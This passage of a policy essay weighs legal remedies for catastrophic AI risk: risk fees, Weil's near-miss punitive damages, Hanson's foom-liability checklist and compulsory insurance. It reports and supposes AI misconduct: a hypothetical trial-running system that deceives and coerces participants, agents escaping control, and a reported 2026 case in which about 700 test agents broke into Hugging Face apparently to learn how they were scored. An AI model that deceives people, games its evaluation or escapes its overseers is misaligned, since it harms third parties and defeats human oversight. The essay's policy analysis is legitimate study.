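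The fee might not reward care very well either. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. If the survey asked only about models of a certain size, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, as can happen when an insurer cannot observe a firm's precautions. To reward care, the experts would have to judge each developer's safeguards separately, and many would know little about what went on inside the companies.

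### Who should get the money?

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a system of matching grants called quadratic financing. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many supporters. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $100 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $25 million each, the project gets (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or $400 million, of which the government pays $300 million.

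The formula favours research that several developers find useful, which none of them wants to pay for alone. It is also open to fraud, because a developer could secretly split its $100 million among four companies and collect the extra $300 million. The government would therefore have to check who was behind each contribution.

Libertarians will say that a compulsory payment set by the state is a tax, and Trout agrees that one could see it as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. He again defends the payment by arguing that the government already bears the risk and should charge for it. But he acknowledges in a footnote that this financial argument fails for extinction, because the government could not pay for that either.

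Lester's theory offers a better defence of charging the developer, since it treats a risk as a cost imposed on people now. But it also implies that the developer owes the money to the people it endangers. A fee of $80 million would come to one cent for each person on Earth, and delivering each payment would cost far more than that. Public spending on research that made everyone safer might be the closest practical substitute, but a person who never agreed to the risk could still object that the government had spent his compensation for him.

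## Can damages for near misses reach harms that nobody could pay for?

Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes charging developers for the risk earlier, when they cause a smaller harm that they can pay for. If an incident did limited damage but could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would compensate the victims as usual and also pay punitive damages that reflected how much worse the incident might have been.

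### How the charge works

Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but the developer could never pay $10 trillion, so most of that expected loss has no effect on its decisions. Suppose the system also causes smaller, related incidents about once every ten years. If the developer had to pay $100 million in punitive damages for each one, it would pay an average of $10 million a year. A precaution that halved both risks would then reduce society's expected catastrophic losses and the developer's expected punitive damages by $5 million a year each.

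Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, had already recommended punitive damages where injurers are not always sued for the harm they cause. If only one victim in four sues, making the injurer pay that victim four times the harm restores the right incentive. Weil extends this reasoning to harms that have not happened and that nobody could sue over if they did.

His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them instead of telling its supervisors, and some participants fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the system had such a narrow goal and that someone caught it. Before release, the developer could not have been sure that a system so willing to deceive would fail in such a limited way. Weil also told AXRP that a failed attempt to seize control would count, for example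 if a system scammed people to build up resources before its owners shut it down.

### Which accidents should carry the charge?

Weil would award damages for a near miss only if the precautions a developer would take against the small harm also make the catastrophe less likely. If a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, better brakes would prevent the next collision but would not reduce the risk of extinction, so the cyclist should get compensation but no extra damages.

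In a follow-up post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil turns this into a formula. The punitive damages in one plaintiff's case are *N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*, where:

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *CT* is all the payable harm the developer could expect to cause.
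- *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *EA* is the average of that measure over all the payable harms.

Economists call a measure like *EP* an elasticity. It is 1 if halving the small harm also halves the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if halving the small harm cuts the catastrophic risk by only a tenth. Suppose half of a system's small incidents involve deception, with an elasticity of 0.9, and the other half are translation errors, with an elasticity of 0.1. If all the incidents do equal harm, the developer would owe damages of $180 million for each deception and $20 million for each translation error. The average is still $100 million, but the developer has much more reason to prevent deception.

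Under the formula, a developer also could not lower its expected punitive damages by preventing only small incidents. If it made them half as common without making the catastrophe any less likely, the punitive damages for each remaining incident would double to $200 million. If it halved the catastrophic risk and small incidents stayed just as common, the punitive damages for each would fall to $50 million.

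Weil is less careful about *CT*. He defines it as the harm the developer could expect to cause, but later suggests that a court could add up the harm the system actually did, which would make the damages far too low. In the example, the court would then award only $10 million after an incident, the expected catastrophic loss for one year. Since an incident happens only once in ten years, the developer would expect to pay $1 million a year for a risk with an expected loss to society of $10 million a year. The court has to divide the $10 million by the yearly chance of an incident. This makes its job harder, because it must estimate how often near misses happen as well as how likely the catastrophe was.

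### The developer must still be able to pay

Near-miss damages are smaller than the unpayable damages they replace, but they can still be enormous. The table shows the punitive damages each incident would require.

| Yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss | If related incidents happen once in 10 years | If they happen once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
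| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

A start-up worth $2 billion could pay only the two smallest of these sums, and would be judgment-proof again for the rest. The sums are larger still for extinction. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the expected harm would be $80 billion, and if the chance of a near miss were only one in ten, the award would have to be $800 billion.

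Weil would therefore combine the damages with compulsory insurance. He would assume that insurers can cover only fairly small losses unless a developer proves otherwise. If a developer showed that it could buy $100 billion of cover, ordinary compensatory damages would deal with losses up to that amount, and only the risk of larger losses would count towards punitive damages. This would give developers a good reason to look for more cover.

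### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a simpler version a year before Weil, in *Foom Liability* (2023). His main concern is "foom", a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He thinks this is less likely than some people do, but wants a policy that does little harm if he is right and helps a lot if he is wrong. He expects many near misses for every disaster, because so many things must go wrong for foom to happen.

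Hanson would make developers strictly liable, require them to insure, and set damages by the formula *D = (M + H) × F^N*. *H* is the actual harm, *M* is a minimum amount added to it, and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* here is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
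- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owners.

Hanson leaves *M* and *F* for others to choose. Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3, and a system does $4 million of harm. The developer owes $5 million if none of the eight conditions is met, 81 times as much ($405 million) if four are met, and about $32.8 billion if all eight are met.

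Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, said he could see such a rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide. Weil objects that the formula weights every condition equally and that many conditions are matters of degree. For example, a system might be only partly self-improving. Another weakness is that the damages depend too much on the harm that happened to occur. A system that did $100 million of harm would cost its developer about fifty times as much as one that did $1 million, even if both came equally close to catastrophe. Weil's own formula avoids this in principle by dividing a fixed expected loss among the victims.

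But Hanson's minimum has the advantage of applying even when an incident hurts almost nobody. If the incident shows eight danger signs, the developer still owes at least $6.6 billion, whereas Weil's formula awards no damages for an incident without compensable harm.

### Hidden incidents and missing warnings

Larger punitive damages give a developer more to gain by hiding a near miss. A victim who lost $1 million might win $101 million in court, so the developer would pay a lot for the victim's silence. That silence would be expensive if the victim could keep the whole award. But Weil would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, and Hanson added in 2024 that some of the money should go to a "much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. If the victim could keep only $11 million of the $101 million, both sides would gain from a secret settlement of $20 million, and the fund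 would get nothing. A legislature that set up such a fund would also need to require developers to report serious incidents and to punish those that conceal them.

Developers might also honestly fix the small failures but leave the large danger in place. Weil says this worries him. His formula works if a developer makes small incidents rarer, but not if the developer eliminates them, because then there is no case in which to charge it for the remaining risk. A developer that trained its system never to deceive anyone in small ways would pay nothing, even if the system would still deceive everyone when it could seize control.

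Some catastrophes may give no warning, and Weil admits that other policies would have to deal with those. He replies that the scheme does not need many near misses, because if a legislature announces the rule in advance, developers only have to expect that a near miss will probably come before a catastrophe. He also thinks a system that would succeed at its first attempt to cause a catastrophe may closely resemble systems that would fail, so a developer unsure which kind it has built should still be careful.

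This is convincing if near misses are fairly common. If they happen once in 1,000 years, the developer's whole incentive depends on an award of $10 billion or more that its managers will probably never see, and overconfident managers would ignore it. Weil expects compulsory insurance to help because an insurer would be more cautious than the managers, but an insurer has no claims history for such an event either.

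### Can a court estimate a one-in-a-million risk?

Weil proposes that experts list the ways in which the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test how likely the system was to be capable of it, and how likely it was to do it if capable. If the first probability is 1 in 100 and the second is 1 in 10,000, the chance of that catastrophe is 1 in a million. The total expected loss from the listed catastrophes is a minimum for *N*, since the experts will have missed some.

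Jurors would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or released the system. The near miss may help them decide which dangers to examine, but it should not change their estimate of the probabilities, because the developer did not know that it would happen. They may find this instruction hard to follow after weeks of hearing about the accident.

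In a commentary for LawAI, Weil points out that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody states the estimate. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers regulation or taxes because the risk is hard to measure. He also argues that juries need not be accurate in each case as long as they are right on average.

When the probabilities are tiny, awards are hard to get right on average, even if juries underestimate the risk as often as they overestimate it. Suppose the correct award is $100 million, but half of all juries put the risk 100 times too low and the other half put it 100 times too high. The awards would be $1 million and $10 billion, and the average would be about $5 billion, fifty times too much. For the start-up worth $2 billion, bankruptcy would limit the average payment to about $1 billion, still ten times too much. A legislature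 could reduce this problem by fixing a formula in advance, and Weil would welcome one if its inputs were easier to estimate than the ones he uses.

Another difficulty is that in almost every American state, damages for a death cover the survivors' losses and the victim's suffering beforehand, but not the value of the victim's life to the victim. A quick and painless extinction would leave no survivors and cause no suffering, so if courts applied the rule literally, the damages would be zero. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

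### What American law allows

Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, both much worse than ordinary carelessness. Weil's scheme would apply them under strict liability, so even developers that had not been careless could owe them. He thinks courts could drop the malice or recklessness requirement but probably won't, since they haven't adopted Polinsky and Shavell's approach either. State legislatures could remove the requirement by statute.

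A statute could not override the US Constitution, which forbids states to take property without due process of law. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would meet this standard. If the victims of a near miss lost $1 million, punitive damages of nine times that sum would be $9 million. The developer would expect to pay $900,000 a year for a risk that costs society $10 million. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, whereas Weil's charge reflects a danger to millions of such people.

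An older case, TXO v. Alliance (1993), is more favourable. The court upheld $10 million of punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the company's scheme could have done far more harm. But the company had acted in bad faith, and the chance of its scheme doing the larger harm was much higher than one in a million. Weil hopes that a statute announcing the damages in advance would ease the court's concern about fair notice to companies. It might, but notice alone would not settle the objection about people outside the lawsuit.

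States also disagree about whether a company may insure itself against punitive damages. California and New York generally forbid it, on the view that punishment fails if someone else pays, while many other states allow it. Where the law forbids it, the start-up worth $2 billion still could not pay a $10 billion award, and no insurer would check its work to avoid having to pay that award. The usual reason for the ban hardly applies here, because Weil wants the developer to bear the expected cost of its risks, and a premium that reflected the danger would achieve that. A legislature that adopted his scheme should therefore let developers insure against these damages, and probably require them to.

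### Punishment or payment?

A developer might still complain that the state was punishing it for a catastrophe that never happened. A theory from the philosopher David McCarthy suggests an answer. He holds that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them, and that anyone who infringes this right owes compensation whether or not harm follows. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends this theory. Lester reaches a similar conclusion by treating risk as a cost.

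This seems to conflict with ordinary law, in which only people who suffer harm collect damages. McCarthy replies that paying everyone at risk in advance, as Nozick considered, is only one way to compensate them. Someone who faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 could instead be guaranteed $100 if the loss occurs, which leaves him as well off beforehand as receiving $10 now would. On this view, ordinary compensatory damages compensate everyone at risk by giving them such a guarantee.

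The guarantee is worth something only if the person giving it can pay. A developer that could pay only one cent on the dollar after a catastrophe has given the people it endangers almost nothing, so on McCarthy's theory it still owes them for the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta, like Nozick, suggest compensating people for a risk of death while they are alive. In their example, taken from McCarthy, medical scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer.

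The legal philosopher Stephen Perry doubts that a risk can itself be a harm. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with a revolver pointed at another person, and the chamber is empty. If earlier physical causes fix every event, the real chance of a shot was zero. Handfield and Pisciotta agree that the risk was not a harm, but say that imposing it was still wrong, given what a reasonable person would have known. Weil estimates catastrophic risk by the same standard, so a developer could not avoid liability by proving afterwards that its system would never have caused a catastrophe.

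Another critic, Arthur Ripstein, argues that theories of this kind cannot explain why the law makes people pay for carelessness. Handfield and Pisciotta answer that the law could define imposing a risk as acting carelessly. Weil needs a broader definition that also covers the risks of unusually dangerous activities done carefully, because otherwise a careful developer would owe nothing for the danger that remained. The broader definition seems reasonable for AI, because developers impose risks on people who do not impose similar risks on them.

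McCarthy's theory therefore gives a good reason to charge developers for risk, but it fits less well with how Weil would collect and distribute the money. If two developers impose the same risk and only one has a near miss, that developer pays $100 million and the other pays nothing, although both infringed the same rights. The money also goes mostly to the wrong people. Split equally among everyone endangered, $100 million would come to only about a cent each, like Trout's fee, but under Weil's proposal a single plaintiff might receive most of it.

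Handfield and Pisciotta suggest an arrangement that would help with both problems. Everyone who imposes a risk would owe its expected cost, and the money would go to people harmed by risks of that kind. In their example, ten drivers each impose on the other nine a 5 per cent risk of a $200 injury. Each driver is liable for nine payments of $10, due only if someone is hurt, and an injured driver receives the full $200. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund for the victims of AI accidents, though no fund could compensate the victims of extinction.

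Nozick also distinguishes punishment from payment. He treats an act as forbidden if it carries a penalty on top of compensation, and one of his ways to permit a risky act is to compensate everyone it puts at risk. A libertarian who accepts McCarthy's theory can regard near-miss damages as a rough form of that compensation. Rothbard would presumably regard anything beyond the actual victims' claims as a penalty for an invasion that never happened.

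### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported this for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The payable harm seems to have been small. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face could presumably also have claimed the cost of investigating the attack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's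 *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

The larger risk was that hundreds of agents could escape their developer's control together and attack an outside company. Wijk and colleagues thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test, which makes the case resemble Weil's clinical trial. Agents pursuing a more ambitious goal might have attacked a hospital or a power company instead. A group of state attorneys general warned that similar conduct could seriously endanger the public, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

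Under Weil's condition about precautions, a court would have to decide which precautions OpenAI should have taken. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks by mistake. Removing those tasks might have prevented this attack, but would have done little to stop agents from breaking out for some other reason. Better isolation and monitoring would have reduced both dangers. If those were the precautions OpenAI should have taken, the break-in is a good candidate for near-miss damages. If a court put the catastrophic risk at one in a million and the chance of such an incident at one in ten, as in the earlier example, the charge would be $100 million.

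The result under Hanson's checklist would be less certain. The attackers were clearly agents, and OpenAI's models can do a wide range of tasks. But the parties could argue over whether the agents deceived anyone intentionally, whether OpenAI monitored them negligently, whether copying data is theft, and whether escaping a test counts as fighting for control. With a multiplier of 3, OpenAI would owe 81 times as much if six conditions were met as it would if only two were.

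A charge of either kind needs someone to bring the case. Hugging Face had the most obvious claim, but Delangue preferred to ask for computing power rather than sue (TechSpot, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). That may be sensible for a company in the same industry as OpenAI. Customers whose data the agents accessed might also sue, though they would have to show a loss. In September a nonprofit called LASST asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

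California, through its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state alleges OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer has identified. If California could prove its allegations, they might amount to recklessness, so a victim who sued might qualify for punitive damages even under existing law.

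The state is instead asking for court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court instead counted every person misled by OpenAI's safety claims, but they would then depend on the number of people misled, not on how close the agents came to a catastrophe.

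Bonta's argument is nevertheless close to Weil's. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. A legislature that agreed could let a public official claim near-miss damages when the victims settle or decline to sue. Officials can also demand evidence that a private victim might never see. But California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. A court could not credibly estimate the danger from those.

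## Does a duty to be covered respect rights better than a ban?

California sued OpenAI after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. In the autumn of 2026, American politicians were also arguing over whether the threat of lawsuits could keep AI developers careful or whether the government needed the power to stop dangerous work in advance.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the leading developers to slow down together. He asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that they could discuss safety. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, answered that they could slow down without a waiver. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks also told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes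 companies pay for harm their products cause.

Three days after the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee that making developers liable was the best way to guarantee safety, and warned against exempting them. Wright (2026) notes in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to protect developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Such an exemption would remove liability for the accidents developers are least able to pay for, so victims could not claim even the assets the firm had.

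Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Bessent later complained that AI companies wanted a "liability shield" while one of their employees warned of a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The complaint is fair, but extinction is the one case in which liability would be useless.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also wants developers to be liable, but he objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he points out that aviation has both liability and regulation. When Senator Josh Hawley asked him in 2023 why Congress should not simply let people sue, he replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that the old laws had gaps. Europe will soon have both for AI. The European Union's AI Act already regulates the most capable models, and Constantin reports that strict product liability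 will cover standalone software there from 9 December 2026.

Marcus is right that the two can coexist, as they do in aviation. But that doesn't show that regulation is justified. A libertarian who thinks force is legitimate only after an injury would say that aviation shouldn't be regulated.

The administration did not rely entirely on lawsuits either. On 9 October its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, and that it is still unsettled whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent causes harm.

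Meanwhile, three senators were negotiating a bill that would go much further. It would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, but the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft would override state AI laws, which could matter to victims because American tort law is mostly state law.

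Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had urged the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, and on the same day a senior Senate Democrat published a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

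A cover requirement falls between these positions. Like a ban, it applies before any harm occurs, but a developer can satisfy it by showing that it could pay for any harm it caused.

### Who should judge the danger in advance?

Legal scholars have had a similar dispute. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) treat tort law as a way to fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation, partly because of the judgment-proof problem and partly because victims may never learn that AI was involved, for example when a criminal uses it to steal their bank details. They still see advantages in lawsuits. Courts can judge new technology case by case, while regulators' rules go out of date, and an industry may find many courts harder to influence than one agency.

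Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that regulators know less than developers and must decide before anything has gone wrong. They can require known precautions, but nobody knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, so the most valuable precautions may still be undiscovered. A developer that expects to pay for its risks has a reason to look for them. Writing for LawAI in 2025, Weil defended liability again, against the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who feared that a patchwork of state rules would hurt small developers.

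The two sides are similar in that both would let somebody stop a release before it did any harm. Weil would require developers of potentially dangerous models to carry insurance that rises with the models' capabilities, or to raise enough capital from investors to cover themselves. A developer that could do neither could not release its system, and Weil admits that this is partly regulation. Van der Merwe and his co-authors would rely mainly on officials, and Weil on insurers and investors who would lose money if they were wrong.

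In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan warns that liability can make a developer in financial trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer with $40 billion has caused $100 billion of harm and expects to be held liable for all of it. If it waits, its owners lose everything. It could instead rush out an untested system that has a 10 per cent chance of earning $100 billion and a 90 per cent chance of doing another $50 billion of harm. If the gamble succeeds, the developer can pay the first victims and its owners keep $40 billion. The gamble is worth an expected $4 billion to the owners but does an expected $45 billion of harm to strangers.

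Liability alone cannot prevent this, because the developer has nothing left to lose. Requiring cover could prevent it. The developer would need cover for the second $50 billion before releasing the system, and an insurer that understood the danger would charge at least $45 billion for that cover.

Ramakrishnan also argues that every form of liability discourages developers from looking for evidence of harm, since victims could use it against them. Insurers can partly solve this problem by demanding tests before they sell a policy, but a developer that expects bad results has a reason to hide them from the insurer too. He concludes that independent experts or officials need legal power to check what developers are doing. A libertarian who objects to that power could consider his suggestion to make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators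 beforehand. This liability applies only after harm, and to the people who made the decisions.

### Trading lawsuits for private oversight

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight (*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A government commission would license several private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose one, which would audit them every year. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm that other people did by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke the licence of an organisation it found had neglected its job, and every developer certified by that organisation would then lose its protection.

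Ball defends the protection with a thought experiment. In a world where humans are still like other apes, somebody finds and starts selling spring water that gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. If the seller were liable for everything people then did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water. Ball adds that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company.

The comparison is persuasive for ordinary fraud but weaker for a model that gives a terrorist instructions for making a virus. A developer can test for that ability and try to block it, while a telephone company can hardly test its lines for fraud. Ball would keep developers liable if a system escaped during testing and began defrauding people, so his scheme would not have protected OpenAI from claims over the break-in at Hugging Face. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, on his blog Hyperdimensional,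 he concedes that people who want liability to improve safety have a point.

The scheme is voluntary, which should appeal to libertarians. A developer that no private organisation would certify could carry on without protection from lawsuits, whereas under a cover requirement, a developer that no insurer would cover would have to stop. But certification would release developers from liability to people who never agreed to give up their claims. After a terrorist attack with a virus, the victims could sue the terrorist, who could not pay, but usually could not sue the certified developer, who might have been able to. If developers owe those victims damages, the state has given away something that belonged to the victims. Rothbard would disagree that the victims had lost anything by this, because in his view only the terrorist wronged them.

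Van der Merwe and colleagues raised a practical objection to such bargains a year before Ball published his. A company that is safe from lawsuits if it meets a standard has less reason to exceed it, and nobody yet knows what a good standard would be.

### What a developer loses under each rule

A ban denies even a careful developer that could pay for the harm it causes the freedom to use its own computers and employ willing engineers, whereas a cover requirement only stops it from doing the same work while leaving victims unpaid. Even Rothbard thinks that people who injure others owe them full damages, so nobody in this debate claims a right to leave victims unpaid. This is the simplest argument for preferring cover, and I see no reason for a libertarian who accepts compensation to reject it.

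The requirement also gives strangers something like the protection that lenders arrange for themselves. A bank can ask for collateral, charge a higher rate or refuse the loan. The people who lived near West Fertilizer's plant became its creditors when it exploded, without having had those choices. But almost anyone might injure somebody one day, and the law doesn't normally let people demand security from everyone who might someday owe them money. If it did, Nozick's worry about a free society would extend to ordinary activities such as cooking on a gas stove. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat the debt as more than a possibility, and Lester supplies one by counting a serious risk as a cost the developer is already imposing.

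Another argument for requiring cover is that it leaves less to officials' judgment. Under the Senate draft, officials would decide case by case which models were too dangerous. Pringle reports that in the same month, President Trump mocked Amodei on social media as a pretend "perfect little angel". A libertarian can see the danger of giving a president the power to block models without assuming that any president would abuse it. A legislature that requires $2 billion of cover sets the same figure for every developer and announces it in advance.

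Officials would still have to decide which developers need cover, which harms it must include, which insurers are sound enough to provide it, and how much cover to require. The amount matters most, because a $50 million requirement would stop hardly any serious developer, while a $20 billion requirement would stop nearly all but the largest.

The most familiar objection to requiring cover is that it penalises people who have harmed nobody. It does, but a ban also penalises them and restricts them more. The objection therefore supports relying on lawsuits alone, as Sacks and Bessent prefer, but is no reason to choose a ban over cover.

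A better reason to hesitate is that a duty to be covered treats rich and poor developers unequally. At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, $500 million of catastrophe cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. That is at least as much as Mistral's annualised revenue in mid-2025, but less than 0.05 per cent of the cash Anthropic held in October 2026. If the two companies built equally dangerous systems, only Anthropic could afford to run one. A developer that buys insurance pays the insurer, and the people it endangers receive nothing unless it hurts them. This differs from the inequalities libertarians usually accept, such as a rich person's ability to buy more land, because a land buyer pays the owner.

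If the danger is only to property, Anthropic and a poor developer are not really imposing the same risk, because Anthropic's victims would get their money back and the poor developer's would not. That argument fails if the accident kills people, because the company's wealth does not help the dead. Insurance could support their families, and people could sell their claims in advance, as Nozick imagined, but a libertarian who thinks that money cannot make up for a death should care how likely the death is, whether or not the developer can pay for it.

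### Can strict liability hurt the people it protects?

Compulsory insurance is only as useful as the liability rule it backs, and strict liability may not always help victims. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, the law professor Mark Geistfeld objects that strict liability makes customers pay twice to insure the same injuries. The strength of that objection depends on how much safer strict liability makes those customers.

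Suppose each user of an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100,000 injury. Injuries cost each user an average of $100 a year, much of it through health insurance premiums. Ball cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. A developer held strictly liable for every injury would therefore have to raise its price by $200 a year per user to deliver $100 in damages. Each user would then bear $200 a year instead of $100, and would gain only if strict liability prevented more than half the injuries.

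This is a good reason not to impose the same rule on every AI product. But the users in the example have a contract with the developer, so they could agree to give up their claims in return for a lower price. A libertarian should let them make that choice and be wary of a legislature that makes it for them because the average user would gain. A stranger who doesn't use the system pays no higher price for it, so he would lose his claim and get nothing in return. Geistfeld's argument is therefore strongest for customers with small injuries and weakest for strangers in a catastrophe, whom a cover requirement is mainly meant to protect.

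### What if no insurer will sell?

Requiring cover is milder than a ban only if developers can get it. Insurers have been excluding AI from their policies. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill on strict liability, describes possible failures as too large for any victim or insurer to absorb. If that is right, a law requiring full insurance against such failures would forbid the work, because insurers would decide not to cover it.

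Weil accepts this consequence, and there is a strong argument that he is right to. If insurers refuse to cover a risk and the developer carries on anyway, strangers bear that risk without being paid for it, though insurers would not accept it at any price. Under Weil's rule, the developer could also turn to its own investors, who can inspect its evidence and stand to gain the most if the system works. If they won't risk their money on its safety either, it is hard to see why strangers should have to bear the risk.

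But an insurer's refusal is weak evidence of danger. Ball recalls that in the 1980s American nurseries, town governments and makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford insurance, or sometimes even get it. The cause was uncertainty about what courts would make them pay. A law requiring them all to have cover would have closed nurseries that were no more dangerous than before. Vaccines needed a separate federal compensation programme to stay on the market.

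Insurers may also refuse because a loss is too large, however unlikely it is. Suppose one AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $50 billion accident, and another has a one-in-ten chance of a $500 million accident. The expected loss is $50,000 a year from the first system and $50 million from the second. An insurer might still cover the second for a high enough premium, but the first could cause a loss well above Trout's $20 billion ceiling. A requirement to insure the full loss would therefore stop the first system, even though its expected loss is a thousand times smaller.

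A libertarian who cares only about unpaid victims could accept that result, because the second system's victims would receive everything they were owed. But at odds of one in a million, the same reasoning would rule out many ordinary activities. A cover requirement therefore needs a risk threshold below which it doesn't apply, and somebody has to estimate whether a system falls below it. Officials or courts would then regain some of the discretion that cover was supposed to remove.

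Insurers' ignorance of a risk can stop a project just as a refusal to cover it would. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may find these risks impossible to insure because their size is so uncertain. If an insurer sells $500 million of cover for $30 million to $50 million a year, and the true chance of an accident is one in 1,000 a year, the developer pays 60 to 100 times the expected loss. A project that earned $20 million a year would have to close, even though its expected harm was only $500,000 a year.

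If no insurer will cover a developer, the legislature is responsible for the resulting ban, whatever the insurers' reasons. An insurer that declines to sell a policy violates nobody's rights, because it never owed anyone a policy. The law uses force when it penalises the developer for working without one. Legislators who require $20 billion of cover, knowing that nobody sells it, have banned the work and need to show that it is dangerous enough to ban.

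*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey 2026) considers how the available insurance should affect the amount of liability it is reasonable to impose. For a rights-based libertarian, what an injurer owes can't depend on whether insurance is available, because the victim's loss is the same either way. But the law can take available insurance into account when deciding how much security to demand in advance. A developer that can get only $500 million of cover would still owe full damages after a $2 billion accident, but it wouldn't have to prove beforehand that it could pay them all.

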